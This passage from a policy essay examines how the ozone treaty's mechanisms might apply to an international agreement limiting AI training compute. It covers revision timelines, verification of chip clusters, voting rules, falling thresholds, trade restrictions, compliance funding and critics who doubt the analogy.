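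They would slow the erosion by restricting research into better training methods, as well as training itself. Restricting research is harder to police than limiting chips. They estimate that the leading AI companies employ about 5,000 researchers, but that millions of people have at least a basic technical knowledge of AI.

### Could the revisions keep up?

The ozone treaty's timetable would be slow for AI, even leaving aside the four years between assessments. A quick adjustment takes about 14 months from proposal to entry into force, with six months' notice before the meeting and another eight months after it, as in 1990. Over that time, the capability available under a fixed compute limit would grow as if the limit had risen 3.6-fold at the slower rate, or 15-fold at Epoch AI's rate of tenfold a year.

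The table gives the same calculation for other intervals.

| Interval | Loosening at 3-fold a year | Loosening at 10-fold a year |
|---|---:|---:|
| 30 days, the life of an emergency change under Scher and colleagues' draft | 1.1-fold | 1.2-fold |
| 6 months, the usual wait after notice of an ozone adjustment | 1.7-fold | 3.2-fold |
| 1 year, Miotti and Wasil's review | 3-fold | 10-fold |
| 3 years, Scher and colleagues' review conference | 27-fold | 1,000-fold |
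| 4 years, the longest gap between ozone assessments | 81-fold | 10,000-fold |

A yearly conference would be too slow at the higher rate unless the initial limit left a wide margin. Scholefield and colleagues cite a recommendation to revise thresholds as often as "every couple of months", which only a standing body with delegated powers could practically do. In Scher and colleagues' draft, the technical body could propose changes between conferences, so the three-year gap between conferences matters less than whether Washington and Beijing would approve the changes.

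### Can governments check a compute limit?

The ozone limits applied to quantities that factories and customs offices could record. Governments can count computation too, because large training runs need thousands of specialised chips and only a few companies make the most advanced ones. Under Scher and colleagues' draft, countries would have 120 days to move every cluster more powerful than 16 Nvidia H100 chips (worth about $500,000 in 2025) to a declared site. Governments would then update their registers of clusters every 90 days.

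Cheating on an AI agreement would be harder to detect than emissions of CFC-11, which scientists could measure in the air. A secret training run leaves no such trace, so governments would have to rely on inspectors, satellite images, electricity records and whistleblowers. *Governing dual-use technologies* (2024), a set of case studies of security agreements, found that the Biological Weapons Convention's lack of formal verification allowed violations and hindered attempts to strengthen the treaty. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) therefore draws mainly on the nuclear and chemical weapons treaties, which have inspections.

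Scher and colleagues propose inspections of suspected sites, with access within 24 hours. But the Executive Council would have to approve each one by consensus, so the United States or China could veto an inspection on its own territory. Both countries would also gather intelligence themselves, which might discourage cheating without giving the other parties proof of it.

### Which mechanisms fit AI?

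#### Binding decisions by qualified majority

Governments let a majority adjust their ozone limits because they knew the chemicals well and could foresee a complete phase-out, but they cannot foresee where AI limits will lead. A lower threshold might barely affect a country, or it might deprive it of a decisive military advantage. Neither the United States nor China is likely to let other countries outvote it on this. *Governing dual-use technologies* suggests that a treaty with global membership could still give the leading AI nations extra decision-making power.

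Scher and colleagues propose giving the two leading countries all the votes at first. Under the law of the least ambitious program, the more reluctant of the two would then set the limit. An AI treaty could help prevent this by keeping the Director-General's lower threshold in force until both governments agreed to raise it. The 1987 ozone treaty had a similar default, under which its last CFC cut would take effect unless a large majority voted against it.

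A government that valued its veto might refuse to sign such a treaty. It would be easier to accept if the Director-General's power to lower the threshold were narrow, for example limited to a factor of ten in a year. The European Commission already has a delegated power of this kind over the AI Act's threshold.

#### Scheduled expert assessments

The ozone panels were effective because they answered narrow questions, such as whether a solvent had a safe replacement. The equivalent question for AI would be how capable models have become at each level of computation. The technical body proposed by Scher and colleagues would study this by testing models that developers had trained within the limits, and would use the results to decide whether the thresholds needed revising.

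It is much harder to establish whether a particular model is safe. Scholefield and colleagues note that small changes in a test's wording can change a model's results considerably, and that Britain's AI safety institute says its tests cannot certify a model as safe. They also cite an argument that failing a test for a dangerous ability is fairly good evidence that a model is safe, but passing does not prove that it is dangerous. For instance, a model that answers biology questions well may still be unable to help a novice make a weapon.

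Expert assessment could therefore transfer well if the panels met often and had access to companies' models. Governments would not need to agree on how likely a catastrophe is to accept a finding that models trained with 10²³ operations can now do what once required 10²⁴. As with ozone, though, a government could accept the finding and still oppose lowering the limit.

#### Fixed schedules

Negotiators could set schedules for ozone-depleting chemicals years ahead because they planned to phase them out completely, or almost completely, and mainly had to judge how fast industry could switch to substitutes. To set a similar schedule for AI, they would have to guess how quickly training will become more efficient.

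If a treaty starts with a training limit of 10²⁴ floating-point operations and divides it by three every year, the limit after three years is 3.7 × 10²². If training efficiency has improved tenfold a year, developers can then legally build models that would once have needed 37 times the original limit. If the treaty instead divides the limit by ten each year, it reaches 10²² after two years. Sixteen H100s can do that much computation in about a week, so inspectors would have to watch clusters that small companies can afford.

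A schedule would still be better than a fixed limit, because the limit would fall even if the parties could not agree on a revision. The parties could correct the rate in response to new measurements, much as parties to the Montreal Protocol can adjust the HFC schedule. But a limit that kept falling would eventually cover ordinary computers.

#### Trade restrictions on outsiders

The threat of a trade ban worked for the Montreal Protocol because countries outside it needed its members' markets and supplies. According to *Lessons from Ozone* (2026), enough of the world economy was inside the treaty by the early 1990s to make staying out costly. AI chips meet this condition better than most goods because few countries can make advanced chips or the machines that produce them. Under Scher and colleagues' draft, only parties could own or operate AI chips and factories that might lead to superintelligence.

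Finished models are much harder to keep out of a country, because anyone can copy them over the internet. Scher and colleagues count 50 to 100 models trained with more than 10²⁴ operations as of mid-2025, many of them released openly. Their draft limits only further training and doesn't recall these models.

Trade restrictions could put strong pressure on most countries to join an AI agreement, but probably not on the United States or China. A country outside the ozone treaty could gain little more than cheaper refrigerants and solvents, whereas a country that kept developing AI while its rivals stopped might gain a large economic and military lead. Scher and colleagues estimate that an American pause would last only about six months before the nearest Chinese company caught up. A joint American and Chinese pause might last a couple of years before another developer caught up. Both countries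 would have to join for other reasons, such as fear of the technology, before a trade ban could bring in other countries.

#### Funding for compliance

The Multilateral Fund could pay the extra cost of replacing CFCs because substitutes existed and an expert could calculate that cost for each factory. *Multinational AGI Consortium (MAGIC)* (2023), a proposal for an international AI laboratory, cites the move from CFCs to HFCs as a precedent for adopting a safer technology. The example is awkward because HFCs strongly warm the climate.

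Specialised systems for tasks such as medical diagnosis are the nearest substitute for ever more capable general models, and Scher and colleagues would allow and encourage them. These systems could provide many of the benefits of AI but wouldn't satisfy a company or government that wants the most capable general system. A country that complied would mainly give up profits and power, and nobody can reliably estimate their value. No fund could plausibly compensate the United States or China for that loss.

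A fund could still pay for inspections, chip registers and regulators' salaries in poorer countries, as the Multilateral Fund does for import licensing offices. Scholefield and colleagues consider trade and a share of AI's benefits the two most promising incentives to join. A country without advanced AI might accept limits in return for access to approved models and computing power.

#### Pledge cycles with a progression rule

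The Paris Agreement lets countries set their own targets because they could not agree on how to divide emissions cuts, and because wide participation has some value even when pledges are weak. Harvard International Review's *Envisioning an AI Paris Agreement*, which considers binding climate treaties as a guide for AI, notes that many scholars favour the Paris model. But one country's weak climate pledge adds a limited amount to warming, while one weak AI pledge could undo the effect of all the strong ones if a single model could cause a catastrophe.

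A progression rule would also have to avoid the problem with Brazil's 2020 climate target, where the percentage stayed the same while the permitted emissions rose. A country that promised never to raise its compute limit would still allow more capable models every year as training became more efficient. The pledge would have to refer to capabilities, which are harder to measure, or require the limit to fall by at least the estimated gain in efficiency.

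Repeated pledges are better suited to measures where a slow start does little damage, such as reporting incidents, publishing test results and opening companies to audits. Scher and colleagues suggest starting with transparency measures and building up to their full agreement in stages. But the early stages could take too long. Tech Policy Press' *After Paris What Future AI Summits Must Learn from Climate Change* notes that the first climate conference, in Berlin, had strong momentum towards binding commitments, yet the Kyoto targets that followed failed to stem global emissions.

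### The argument that the analogy fails

Some critics think the ozone treaty has little to teach about AI. A commenter on a 2024 Effective Altruism Forum post by Tom Dlal called ozone depletion "an exceptionally easy problem to solve" because a few plants made the chemicals and replacing them was simple, and argued that the treaty's success should not raise hopes for climate change or AI. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) lists further differences: AI develops faster, involves more varied actors and has more immediate effects on competition.

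Another commenter replied that AI is also concentrated in a handful of companies, which were then all in one country. The point about concentration is still reasonable, but the companies are no longer all in one country. Finke cites an estimate that Chinese models have been about seven months behind American ones on average since 2023. The companies that could be regulated most easily are therefore split between two rival powers, to a greater extent than the CFC makers ever were.

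Replacing CFCs also looks easier in hindsight. *Lessons from Ozone* points out that DuPont had argued for years that alternatives were technically impossible, then announced workable ones shortly after governments signed the treaty. Strict AI limits might similarly encourage research into safer designs. But DuPont had patented a way to make one replacement as early as 1980, and chemists could test whether a new gas harmed ozone. AI researchers have no comparable design in reserve and no agreed test that would prove one safe.

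A more serious difference is that the ozone parties could learn from damage as it happened. They started with a weak limit, measured the ozone losses and tightened the limit twice in five years. Scher and colleagues believe that nobody can be allowed to build superintelligence even once, which would rule out waiting for the equivalent of an ozone hole. People who expect AI's harms to arrive gradually can reasonably give more weight to the ozone experience, but they would still need a wide safety margin because the limit would loosen while they waited for evidence.

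An analogy can also be useful where two cases differ. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviewed 43 works that draw lessons for AI from nuclear history and found that many uses of the analogy did not depend on close similarity. A past case can supply concepts, make an ambitious proposal easier to discuss, or show which policies would fail. The Stimson Center's *The Remarkable Story of the Montreal Protocol with Lessons for Cyberspace* (2024) similarly draws on the ozone treaty's mix of binding commitments, regular reporting, incentives and penalties for ideas about cyber threats.

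Finke proposes adapting the two stages of the ozone treaties to AI. In 1985 governments signed the Vienna Convention, which committed them to research on the ozone layer but set no binding limits. They added those limits two years later in the Montreal Protocol. Finke argues that AI moves too fast for this order. An AI treaty would instead set binding limits at the start, and the parties would use the following years to work out when they could safely relax them.
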